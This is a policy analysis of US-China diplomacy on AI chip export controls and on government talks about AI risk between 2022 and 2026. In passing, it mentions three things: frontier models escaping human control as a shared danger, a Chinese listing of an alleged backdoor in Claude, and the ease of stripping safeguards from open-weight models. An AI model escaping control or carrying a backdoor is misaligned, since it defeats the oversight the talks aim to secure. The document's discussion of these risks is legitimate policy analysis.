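# Chip Security and AI Cooperation in Diplomacy Between the United States and China: How the Two Agendas Differ and Whether They Can Be Pursued Separately

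## Why chips and AI risk became two subjects of diplomacy

The United States and China deal with each other over artificial intelligence (AI) on two subjects, chips and risk. American officials restrict the sale to China of the processors that companies use to build and run the strongest AI systems, and Chinese officials press them to lift the restrictions or answer with restrictions of their own. These talks and restrictions make up the chip channel. The AI channel consists of official talks about accidents, attacks and military uses of AI that could harm both countries and that neither government can prevent alone.

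The chip dispute took its present form in October 2022, when the US government cut China off from the most powerful AI chips. In November 2023, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco and agreed to start talks on AI. Both have been subjects of diplomacy since then, which raises the question of whether the two governments can cooperate on the dangers of AI while one denies the other the most powerful chips for building it.

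### AI chips and the firms that can withhold them

An AI chip is a processor that performs huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at the same time. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first built to draw images in video games. The American company Nvidia designs the ones in greatest demand. AI models need this arithmetic because they are essentially long lists of numbers, called parameters. To train a model, developers run text through it in tokens (words or pieces of words), compare its prediction of each next token with the real one, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this trillions of times. Developers call the processing power this requires "compute."

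As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations for every parameter and every token. A model with one trillion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens of text, therefore needs about 10^26 operations. California's AI safety law counts models above that threshold as frontier models, though most people use the term more loosely for the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Nvidia's H200 performs just under 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training, and in practice they get perhaps 40 per cent of that. At that rate, one H200 would need almost 8,000 years to train the model, while 30,000 would need a little over three months. Better algorithms lower these figures every year, but a developer with a few hundred chips still can't train models on the same scale as one with tens of thousands.

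Running a finished model takes chips too. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, needs eight of them to load one copy. A company that serves millions of people, or whose models work for hours on a programming task, needs many copies. Limits on chips therefore affect how widely a country can use AI as well as how good its models can become. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum on the May 2026 summit, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes that China's top AI firms want American computing power especially for work where Chinese chips offer no real substitute.

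Few companies can supply the hardware for advanced AI. Nvidia designs its processors, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of them. TSMC depends on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. The most advanced memory comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The US government claims authority over many foreign-made chips if American software or tools were used to make them, so it can stop a factory in Taiwan from selling them. Taiwan's government bars TSMC from taking its most advanced manufacturing processes overseas, as Feifei Hung describes in the DigiChina forum.

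China has a comparable hold over rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and electronics, because Chinese plants refine most of the world's supply. It restricted their export in 2025. President Donald Trump and Xi struck a truce that October in Busan, South Korea. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), China committed to effectively end these controls and its retaliation against American chip makers. In the DigiChina forum, Junmin Wang, a sociologist at the University of Memphis, describes a more limited step, a suspension of the controls until November 2026.

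### A rule takes one government, a commitment takes two

An export control forbids sending goods, software or know-how abroad without a government licence. A government can impose one without the consent of the country it targets. On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, filed a rule on remote access, which is the use of chips in another country's data centre over a network. Remote access lets a Chinese company train a model without importing anything. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, and for most shipments of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,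 Brazil and Thailand. The rule took effect three days after filing.

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) could only react. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the ministry's spokesperson threatened countermeasures and, in the same statement, asked the US to return to consultation. In much of the diplomacy over chips, one government likewise acts first and the other then bargains to have the action reversed.

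A licence only permits a sale, though, and the buyer's government can still block it, so the trade needs the consent of both governments. By May 2026 the Trump administration had approved the sale of H200s to Chinese AI firms, but Beijing held up the deal, as Aidan Powers-Riggs of the Center for Strategic and International Studies notes in the DigiChina forum. He adds that Chinese leaders might continue to do so because the purchase would tie China's AI industry more closely to supply chains that run through Taiwan.

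A negotiated commitment needs both governments from the start. In September 2026, during Xi's state visit to Washington, they agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither government could have created the incident channel alone, because a warning is useful only if the other side receives it. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which match closely except for the name. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, after Trump's preferred term for the technology, and the Chinese State Council calls them the AI Dialogue. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the dialogue another task, sharing methods for testing AI systems.

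*Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026), by four researchers at Fudan University's centre for AI governance, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the two countries had narrowed the AI agenda to three dangers: frontier models that fail or escape control, autonomous weapons that behave in ways their operators did not intend, and large attacks by terrorists or criminals using openly available models. Such groups can download a Chinese or an American model and use it against either country.

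Lee traces part of the new urgency to Mythos, a model with formidable cyber abilities that the American company Anthropic had released only to a limited set of users. Chinese officials at first suspected hype, or a pretext for restricting Chinese access. Later they began to worry that American firms could develop such tools, keep them from China, and leave Chinese telecom networks and infrastructure exposed. Lee thinks this worry gives China a real incentive to support common practices on misuse and crisis communication. It also gives China an equally clear incentive to obtain chips that Chinese firms could use to build models of the same strength.

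### The offices on each side

In the American government, the Treasury Department now has the widest role. Bessent leads the trade rounds with China, and Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported in July that he would also head the American delegation to the first official AI talks under Trump. The Commerce Department, under Secretary Howard Lutnick, has formal charge of export controls through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes the rules and decides on licences. But the bureau's press release for the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credited the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is odd for an agency's own regulation. Bessent had by then spoken publicly of differences between the Treasury's and Lutnick's views on chip restrictions, which he played down a few days later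 in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The National Security Council is the White House body that coordinates security policy across departments. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, negotiates tariffs and trade agreements and joins Bessent in the talks with China. The State Department handles diplomacy in general. Officials from the State Department and the National Security Council led the American team at the first official AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024.

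Vice Premier He Lifeng leads the trade talks for China, backed by MOFCOM, which also runs the country's export controls. According to Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026), MOFCOM tightened controls on drone components bound for the United States in August 2026, in response to measures by two American agencies that did not involve BIS.

The Foreign Ministry led the Chinese team in Geneva and speaks for the government on both subjects. In May 2026, its spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold AI talks (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Six months later, he condemned the remote-access rule and said it ran counter to understandings the two sides had reached (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026).

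The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates the internet and AI services offered to the Chinese public, and it also has a say on chips. In July 2025 it summoned Nvidia over suspected hidden functions in the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. "Chip security" therefore has two meanings. American officials use the phrase for keeping advanced chips from unauthorised users and uses, while Chinese officials also use it for keeping foreign chips free of functions that could track or disable them.

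Different officials handled the two subjects at first. Commerce officials wrote the chip rules of 2022, while diplomats and security staff went to the AI talks in Geneva. The Fudan University researchers, citing Reuters, say the trade teams have since taken over most of the coordination on AI because they already meet often and have a stable channel of communication. The researchers expected this to shift the AI dialogue towards trade matters, including export controls. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two teams also discussed AI when He, Bessent and Greer held trade talks in New York on 20 September 2026. But the passage on the AI dialogue that the governments published a week later covers risks, benefits and incidents, and does not mention chips.

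All of these are Track 1 talks, which are between officials. Track 2 talks are between experts who do not speak for their governments. When the same officials handle two subjects, they can use issue linkage, which means making agreement on one depend on agreement on the other. For example, the United States might ease chip controls only in return for Chinese commitments on AI safety. Officials can instead use compartmentalisation, which means continuing talks on one subject whatever happens on the others.

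### Timeline, October 2022 to December 2026

| Date | Chips | AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines | |
| October 2023 | BIS widens the restrictions to more chips | |
| November 2023 | | Biden and Xi agree near San Francisco to start official AI talks |
| May 2024 | | Officials hold the first AI dialogue, in Geneva |
| November 2024 | | Biden and Xi affirm in Lima that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons |
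| December 2024 | BIS adds controls on advanced memory for AI chips | |
| April 2025 | China restricts exports of several rare earths | |
| April 2025 | The US government requires licences for Nvidia's H20 | |
| July 2025 | The Cyberspace Administration summons Nvidia over the H20 | |
| October 2025 | Trump and Xi agree a truce in Busan that covers rare earths | Trump and Xi name AI in Busan as an area for cooperation |
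| December 2025 | Trump says he will allow H200 sales to approved Chinese buyers | |
| May 2026 | H200 sales remain stalled after the Beijing summit | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to hold an AI dialogue |
| 20 September 2026 | He, Bessent and Greer hold trade talks in New York | The same teams discuss AI |
| 23–25 September 2026 | | Trump and Xi agree in Washington on the SI Dialogue and an incident channel |
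| 16 November 2026 | BIS files its remote-access rule | |
| 17 November 2026 | MOFCOM threatens countermeasures | |
| 19 November 2026 | The remote-access rule takes effect | Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen, by Bessent's account, to keep humans in military decisions that use AI |
| Mid-December 2026 | Trump and Xi are due to meet in Miami, with the tariff truce still open | |

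## The chip channel: what is negotiated, by whom and with what leverage

In bargaining over chips, Washington usually issues a rule, Beijing responds with a restriction, and trade negotiators suspend part of each. Companies then apply for licences, which may or may not lead to shipments. This pattern dates only from 2025, because the American side at first refused to bargain over export controls.

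### From explaining controls to trading them

In August 2023 the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, went to Beijing and agreed with her Chinese counterpart, Wang Wentao, to set up an export control enforcement information exchange. Officials held the first meeting the next day. Raimondo presented the exchange as a way to explain American rules and reduce misunderstandings, and said she would not negotiate on national security. Seven weeks later BIS widened its 2022 chip restrictions.

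The tariff war of 2025 ended that separation. In April Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods, in steps, to 145 per cent, and his administration started requiring export licences for Nvidia's H20. China raised its own tariffs to 125 per cent and required a licence for each export of seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) describes these two as critical for the magnets in electric vehicles, wind turbines and missiles. Within two months some car makers had halted production because they could not get magnets.

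Bessent, Greer and He met in Geneva on 10 and 11 May 2025. They cut tariffs on each side by 115 percentage points and set up the economic and trade consultation mechanism, through which the two teams still hold rounds of talks. China also promised to suspend or remove the non-tariff measures it had taken since 2 April.

Export controls nearly ended the deal. Days after the Geneva talks, BIS warned that companies using AI chips from Huawei, China's leading designer, anywhere in the world risked breaking American law. MOFCOM accused the United States of undermining the agreement. American officials complained that China was issuing rare earth licences too slowly, and at the end of May they restricted sales of chip-design software to China.

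The second round, in London in June, undid most of this. China agreed to approve rare earth exports, and the US lifted the software restrictions in early July. Later that month the administration said it would license the H20 after all. Treasury Secretary Bessent described the chip as something the American side had used to negotiate in Geneva and London, openly treating a national security control as a concession two years after Raimondo's visit.

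The concession turned out to be worth little. The Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia within weeks, and Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20.

The rounds in Stockholm in July and Madrid in September dealt mainly with extending the tariff truce and the ownership of TikTok. New controls continued between the two rounds. Two days before the Madrid round, BIS put 23 Chinese organisations on the Entity List, which names foreign companies that American firms may not supply without a licence. The next day, China opened an anti-dumping case against American analogue chips.

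### The Affiliates Rule and the rare earth controls

The Entity List had a well-known gap, because a listed company could still buy through a subsidiary that BIS had not listed. BIS closed the gap on 29 September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule. *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, a note by Egan, Fisch and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, explains the rule in detail. The rule extended the restrictions to any non-American company at least 50 per cent owned by listed parties, directly or through a chain of other companies. Exporters had to add the stakes together, so the rule covered a company if two listed companies each held 25 per cent of it. The rule also covered companies owned in the same way by parties on the Military End User List or under certain Treasury sanctions.

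The rule meant that exporters had to trace the shareholders of every foreign customer. It also cut off a large and uncertain number of Chinese companies from American goods overnight, and MOFCOM called it an abuse of export controls.

On 9 October China announced its broadest rare earth controls so far. They added five elements (holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium) to the seven controlled since April, and also covered processing technology and equipment. According to Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026), the package consisted of six notices and included some superhard materials, lithium batteries and their anode materials. The Affiliates Rule had appeared only ten days earlier, and six notices with technical product lists take longer than that to write, so Chinese officials had probably prepared much of the package beforehand.

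The most far-reaching part concerned goods made outside China. As Global Rift notes, China claimed authority for the first time over foreign products that contain Chinese rare earths, much as the US does over foreign chips made with American technology. The threshold was 0.1 per cent of a product's value. MOFCOM would review applications to use the materials in advanced chips case by case, which gave it a possible say over factories in Taiwan and South Korea.

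Trump threatened a further 100 per cent tariff from 1 November. Negotiators worked out a framework in Kuala Lumpur on 25 and 26 October, and the presidents approved it in Busan four days later. The US suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year from 10 November 2025, and China suspended its October controls for the same period. Egan and colleagues point out that although the suspension of the rule came out of a deal with China, BIS suspended it for everyone, including affiliates of listed companies with no connection to China.

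Each government gave up a measure that was no more than about six weeks old. The American chip controls of 2022 and 2023 stayed in place, as did China's licensing of the first seven rare earths, so the two countries were roughly back where they had been in September 2025. Both governments also learned that they can impose a new restriction and later offer to lift it as a concession.

BIS wrote the suspension so that the Affiliates Rule would return automatically on 10 November 2026 unless the bureau acted, which put the burden on whoever wanted the truce to continue. On 5 November, BIS filed its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which keeps the rule on hold until 10 January 2027. MOFCOM announced on 9 November that China's pause would run to the same date. The ministry gave no other details, but AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new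 rare earth controls until January* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the extension as part of a broader suspension of tariffs and countermeasures while the two sides negotiate a lasting trade deal.

China extended two other pauses in its export controls in November. One suspends a ban on sales to named American organisations (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities*, 2026). The other suspends controls on gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chips and weapons (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026). Some of the strictest Chinese measures have never been part of the truce.

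| Measure | What it restricts | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Affiliates Rule, September 2025 | Exports to companies that listed parties own by half or more | On hold until 10 January 2027 |
| China's rare earth and battery controls, October 2025 | Five more rare earths, technology, batteries, and foreign goods with Chinese rare earths | On hold until 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on 16 US entities, April 2025 | Dual-use goods, meaning those with civilian and military uses | On hold for two months from 10 November; exporters must still apply for licences |
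| China's 2024 notice, second clause | Gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the US, with stricter checks on graphite | On hold until 27 January 2027 |
| China's 2024 notice, first clause | Dual-use goods for US military users or uses | In force |
| China's rare earth licensing, April 2025 | Seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | In force |
| US chip controls, 2022 and 2023 | Advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines | In force, with case-by-case review for the H200 |

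The truce has also affected controls that BIS might otherwise have issued. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in July 2026 that the Commerce Department had added no Chinese company to its export control list since October, the longest gap in more than a decade. Reuters had reported a month earlier that the department was holding off on listing more than 100 companies its officials had flagged as security risks, including the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory maker ChangXin Memory Technologies. Two people familiar with the matter said the administration wanted to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. If they are right, China's hold over rare earths has delayed new listings as well as securing the suspension of a single rule.

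### The January 2026 rule on the H200

None of this formally covered the most powerful chips. On 8 December 2025, about five weeks after Busan, Trump announced that the US would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. In exchange, the US government would take a 25 per cent fee, according to JD Supra. BIS put the policy into law on 15 January 2026.

Until then, BIS had reviewed such applications under a presumption of denial, meaning officials refused them unless the applicant gave a strong reason to approve. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review, in which officials weigh each sale and may still refuse it.

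The rule covers chips with a "total processing performance" below 21,000. BIS calculates this by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of just under 16,000. The MI325X scores about 20,900, so BIS seems to have set this limit to fit it. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are well above the limit. A chip's memory bandwidth, the speed at which it exchanges data with its memory, must also be below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

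An exporter must then meet several conditions, the first of which protect American customers. It must certify that the sale will not delay any order from a buyer in the United States or use factory capacity that would otherwise make chips for such buyers. Its total exports of a model to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped for use in the United States since the model went on sale. Nvidia, for example, may sell at most one H200 to China and Macau for every two it has shipped for American use.

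An independent laboratory in the United States must also test samples from every shipment to confirm that the chips perform as the exporter described. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to enter the United States for this testing before they can go to China, and the government collects its 25 per cent as an import tariff. This is useful because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

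The remaining conditions concern the Chinese buyer. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons use. It must also describe the data centre's physical security and how the buyer screens its customers, and list any remote users headquartered in China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran. If the buyer rents out computing power, neither it nor its customers may share model weights (the parameters of a trained model) with anyone not named in the licence, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop a developer using rented H200s from publishing its model for anyone to download, as many Chinese developers do.

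BIS can enforce some of the conditions much more firmly than others. American officials can check sales figures and laboratory results at home, but they cannot inspect a Chinese data centre without Chinese permission, so they depend largely on what the buyer tells the exporter about what happens inside. The rule provides that BIS will "routinely confirm" the certifications but does not specify how.

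Under the rule, Chinese companies could seek H200s for use in China, but BIS kept the presumption of denial for their subsidiaries in most other countries.

### Licences without shipments

By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy H200s, but no chips had arrived. In mid-July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that exports so far had been "minimal". By then the department had approved more buyers, including a unit of the telecoms company ZTE.

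The first sizeable deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200 chips, according to *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the United States allowed each company up to 100,000, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. By the measure used earlier, 10,000 H200s would take nearly ten months to train a model at California's frontier threshold, and the full 100,000 would take about one month.

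In early November, about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld permission for large imports, two people told Reuters (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). Hong Kong is a convenient place to hold them because American export rules treat it as part of China, but it is a separate customs territory, so chips there have not yet entered the mainland.

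On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth of them in the quarter to 25 October, as AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports.

Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales is hard to reconcile with the estimated stockpile of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on China's unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier. The earlier price was a little under $40,000 per chip, including the server. At $30,000 to $40,000 each, $2.4 billion would cover 60,000 to 80,000 chips, which fits deliveries of about 10,000 each to several companies, but 600,000 chips would be worth around $20 billion. Either Nvidia had not booked most of the stockpile as sales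 by late October, or the stockpile estimate is too high. In both cases, mainland buyers have probably received tens of thousands of chips through licensed sales, while the United States has permitted up to a million.

### Why so few chips arrived

American paperwork accounts for some of the early delay. The rule took effect in January, but exporters had to gather certificates, and approvals were still coming through in the summer. But BIS was not stalling by then. Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, an article in the technology publication The Information.

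Low demand is an even weaker explanation. Chinese companies were paying triple the old price for H200 servers and buying through intermediaries. Reuters also reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful product that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion.

There is strong evidence that the Chinese government is limiting purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips. In July, according to AsiaOne, The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could get permission for limited numbers of H200s to train models. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. Officials wanted companies to give priority to Chinese processors for inference, which means running finished models. This is a sensible way to ration a foreign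 product, because Nvidia's chips and software are hardest to replace in training, while inference offers Huawei and other Chinese designers a large market in which to improve.

American officials supported selling the H200 partly because they expected it to keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's hardware and leave Huawei with fewer customers. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) refers to a warning by David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, that China was "rejecting" the chip and outfoxing the American strategy. The BIS rule came out at about the same time.

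The pattern of approvals looks more like industrial policy than a bargaining tactic, with the trade talks a secondary concern. Beijing's refusal could also be a way to hold out for something better, such as Blackwell chips, and Beijing would lose little by it if domestic supply is growing anyway. But that tactic would not require treating training and inference separately.

Nvidia's own halt in November is harder to explain. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether it was permanent. She spoke a day after BIS filed its rule on remote access, and three weeks after the end of a quarter in which Beijing had let in only small batches of chips, so either government's policy could have prompted the decision. Harvey Jones, the company's chair, said only that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips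 to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

### Chinese-owned companies abroad

While few licensed chips reached China, more advanced ones may have been reaching Chinese companies outside the country. From November 2023, exporters needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips went to a subsidiary in a country such as Malaysia. In January 2025 the Biden administration's "diffusion rule" set up a worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration dropped that rule four months later, and it was no longer clear whether the 2023 requirement still applied.

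BIS answered on Sunday, 31 May 2026, with guidance that the 2023 requirement remained in full force wherever the subsidiary operates, as CM Trade Law (2026) explains. The guidance made no formal change, since BIS considered the requirement still valid, but it confirmed that exporters had been unsure for about a year. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that Nvidia's most sophisticated chips, Blackwell and Rubin, might have gone to Chinese subsidiaries for much of that time, but that nobody knew how many. Tom's Hardware cited an unconfirmed claim of hundreds of thousands, and BIS has published no count. A number that large would far exceed the licensed H200 deliveries and would help explain why Chinese companies could tolerate Beijing's limits on imports.

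The guidance let data centres that had received the chips without a licence go on using them until further notice, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. At the July hearing, the Republican congressman Bill Huizenga asked Kessler why BIS would let Chinese companies keep Blackwells they had obtained by smuggling or through loopholes. Kessler replied that companies without a licence should report the violation themselves, which Huizenga called talking in circles.

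Among American lawmakers, Meeks objected to the sales BIS had approved and said that Trump had turned export controls into "a bargaining chip in broader negotiations with China", while Huizenga criticised BIS for failing to stop other sales.

### What each government says it wants

American officials have given two conflicting reasons for their chip policy. In the H200 rule, BIS cites "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority". In BIS's press release on the rule, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Kessler says that selling the chip to China "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The first aim calls for keeping computing power from Chinese developers, while the second calls for supplying them with enough to keep them using American products.

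The H200 policy is meant to serve both aims by allowing sales of a chip that is useful but no longer the best. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the remote-access rule in November 2026, it again paired "promoting the global adoption of American technology" with keeping sensitive technology from those who would use it against the United States. Neither text lists the 25 per cent fee or the wish for calm in the trade talks as a purpose, although both have plainly shaped what the bureau does.

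Chinese officials call American controls economic coercion and want Washington to withdraw them. They describe their own controls in terms of security and law. MOFCOM's spokesperson said in November that the ministry would review applications to supply the 16 American entities and grant licenses for those that meet the requirements. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, told Global Times that the latest extension showed "continued goodwill and flexibility". He also said that China's controls protect national security and help to prevent wider international instability, a justification American officials could also give for theirs.

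In the longer term, China aims to stop needing relief from US export controls. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, that China should build AI hardware and software under its own control. Around the same time, Washington tightened the rules on the H20 chip, and China responded by using its hold over rare earths. By the end of 2026 the positions had partly reversed, with American officials hurrying to approve a far stronger chip and Chinese officials deciding how tightly to limit its import.

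China still cares about American controls. Its companies want Nvidia's chips for training, and no government likes to have its companies blacklisted or cut off from foreign data centres. MOFCOM's threat of countermeasures over remote access shows that China still reacts to new restrictions. But permission to buy the H200 has become a weak offer. The suspension of the Affiliates Rule has held its value much better. China has now traded its strongest controls for it twice, the second time for only two months.

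## The AI channel: from the Geneva meeting of 2024 to the dialogue of 2026

The AI channel has produced much less than the chip channel, and nothing that requires an AI company in either country to change what it does. From November 2023 to September 2026, American and Chinese officials held two publicly known exchanges on the risks of AI, more than two years apart. The two governments also issued one sentence on nuclear weapons and three on setting up further talks.

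### Woodside and Geneva

Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023 and agreed to reopen military communications. China had suspended talks on military matters, law enforcement and climate in August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024), the presidents also affirmed that government experts from both countries should meet to address the risks of advanced AI systems. That left open which risks they meant, and officials took six months to arrange the first meeting.

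The Geneva meeting took place on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who was responsible for technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American team, which also included Commerce Department officials. China sent representatives from the Foreign Ministry, the science and industry ministries, the Cyberspace Administration, the state planning agency and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. The Chinese co-chair was Yang Tao, a director-general at the Foreign Ministry (Zhang 2024, China Daily). Yang's department handles relations with North America and Oceania. For its AI dialogue with Britain, China instead chose the head of the ministry's arms control department, who also coordinates the ministry's work on AI.

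The governments published separate accounts and no joint statement. The Americans called the discussion "candid and constructive", and in diplomatic language "candid" usually means open disagreement. Their account covered each side's approach to AI safety and recorded American concern about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). It did not mention chips. The Chinese account covered technological risks, global governance and "other issues of concern". According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, these included American restrictions on China's AI industry, among them export controls on chips, to which the Chinese side objected strongly. Chinese officials therefore brought the chip dispute into the AI channel at its first meeting. They also wanted the United Nations at the centre of any rules for AI, while the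 Americans spoke only of building a "global consensus".

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame the Geneva meeting's poor result on a mismatch between the delegations. They write that the United States sent technical experts to talk about the dangers of AI and China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion veered into politics and trade. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* is more critical of the American side. It objects that generalists from the diplomatic service and the National Security Council ran the channel, and that neither government had an institution with both the skill to test advanced models and authority over them.

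Both accounts are partly true. Chhabra and Center specialised in technology policy, but neither ran an office that tests models. China did bring technical ministries, but its team was led by a diplomat responsible for relations with the United States, and the chip controls were an obvious issue for someone in that job to raise. The Americans also came with a political complaint, about Chinese misuse of AI, so the make-up of the Chinese team can't be the whole explanation. Geopolitechs suggests that China treated the meeting as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate, while the United States treated it as a specialised security channel. The two governments later agreed to hold a second round, but Biden left office before it happened.

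### What the Lima statement commits to

In November 2024 Biden and Xi held their last meeting as presidents at the Asia-Pacific summit in Lima. They affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Officials had discussed nuclear command and control in a working group that year, and their work probably contributed to the statement. In mid-2026 the Asia Society still counted the statement as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

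The sentence covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, and requires that a human make it. Either country may still use AI to detect incoming missiles, sort intelligence, plan targets or advise a president on how to respond. If a president orders a nuclear strike because an AI system wrongly detected an attack, a human has still made the decision. The sentence does not define control, provide for inspections or cover conventional weapons. In November 2026, by Bessent's account, Trump and Xi extended the idea to military decisions in general. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, he would rather have the two governments agree on detailed methods for assessing the risks, and bring in Britain, France and Russia.

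MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither president made the promise in exchange for the other's. Each government thought it sensible to keep humans in charge of its own nuclear weapons, whatever the other did, and they negotiated only when and where to announce it. The statement is therefore a weak constraint, because it rules out something neither government was planning. It is probably also durable, since neither government gave anything up to make it and neither would gain much by withdrawing it.

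### The revival of 2026

The Geneva channel and the State Department post that Center had held both ended with the change of administration in January 2025. Trump's officials showed little interest in replacing the channel until Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026.

The following month, around the time of the Beijing summit, Bessent told CNBC that the two "A.I. superpowers" would start talking and set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". He expected talks within four to eight weeks and counted them among the summit's three most important achievements. Trump sounded less sure. He told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails for AI, but that they were hard to agree on "when we are competing with each other". The Chinese Foreign Ministry announced the dialogue on 19 May, but the White House made no formal announcement.

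Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models from criminals and terrorists would, if applied strictly, burden Chinese companies much more than American ones. A company like Anthropic runs its best models on its own servers, so outsiders have to steal the weights or get past the company's safeguards. Most Chinese developers publish their weights, so anyone can remove the safeguards. MacCarthy and Schonander advise the American side not to press China on this, because Chinese officials would see the pressure as a way of holding back their industry and because the Trump administration itself encourages open models.

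By mid-July Bessent's eight weeks had passed without a meeting. There was a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest body. MacCarthy and Schonander worried that someone of that rank would again make the talks political, and wanted both governments to pair senior officials with people who understand AI models.

Relations over AI worsened in the meantime. After the Chinese company Moonshot released a model close to the American frontier, Bessent floated sanctions against Chinese AI companies. A Chinese government database of software flaws listed what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba told its staff to stop using Claude. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes both episodes. In early September Xiao, deputy director of Tsinghua's security studies centre, also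 criticised her own government for not setting out a clear agenda or specific goals. As a result, she wrote, the United States was shaping much of what the two sides might discuss.

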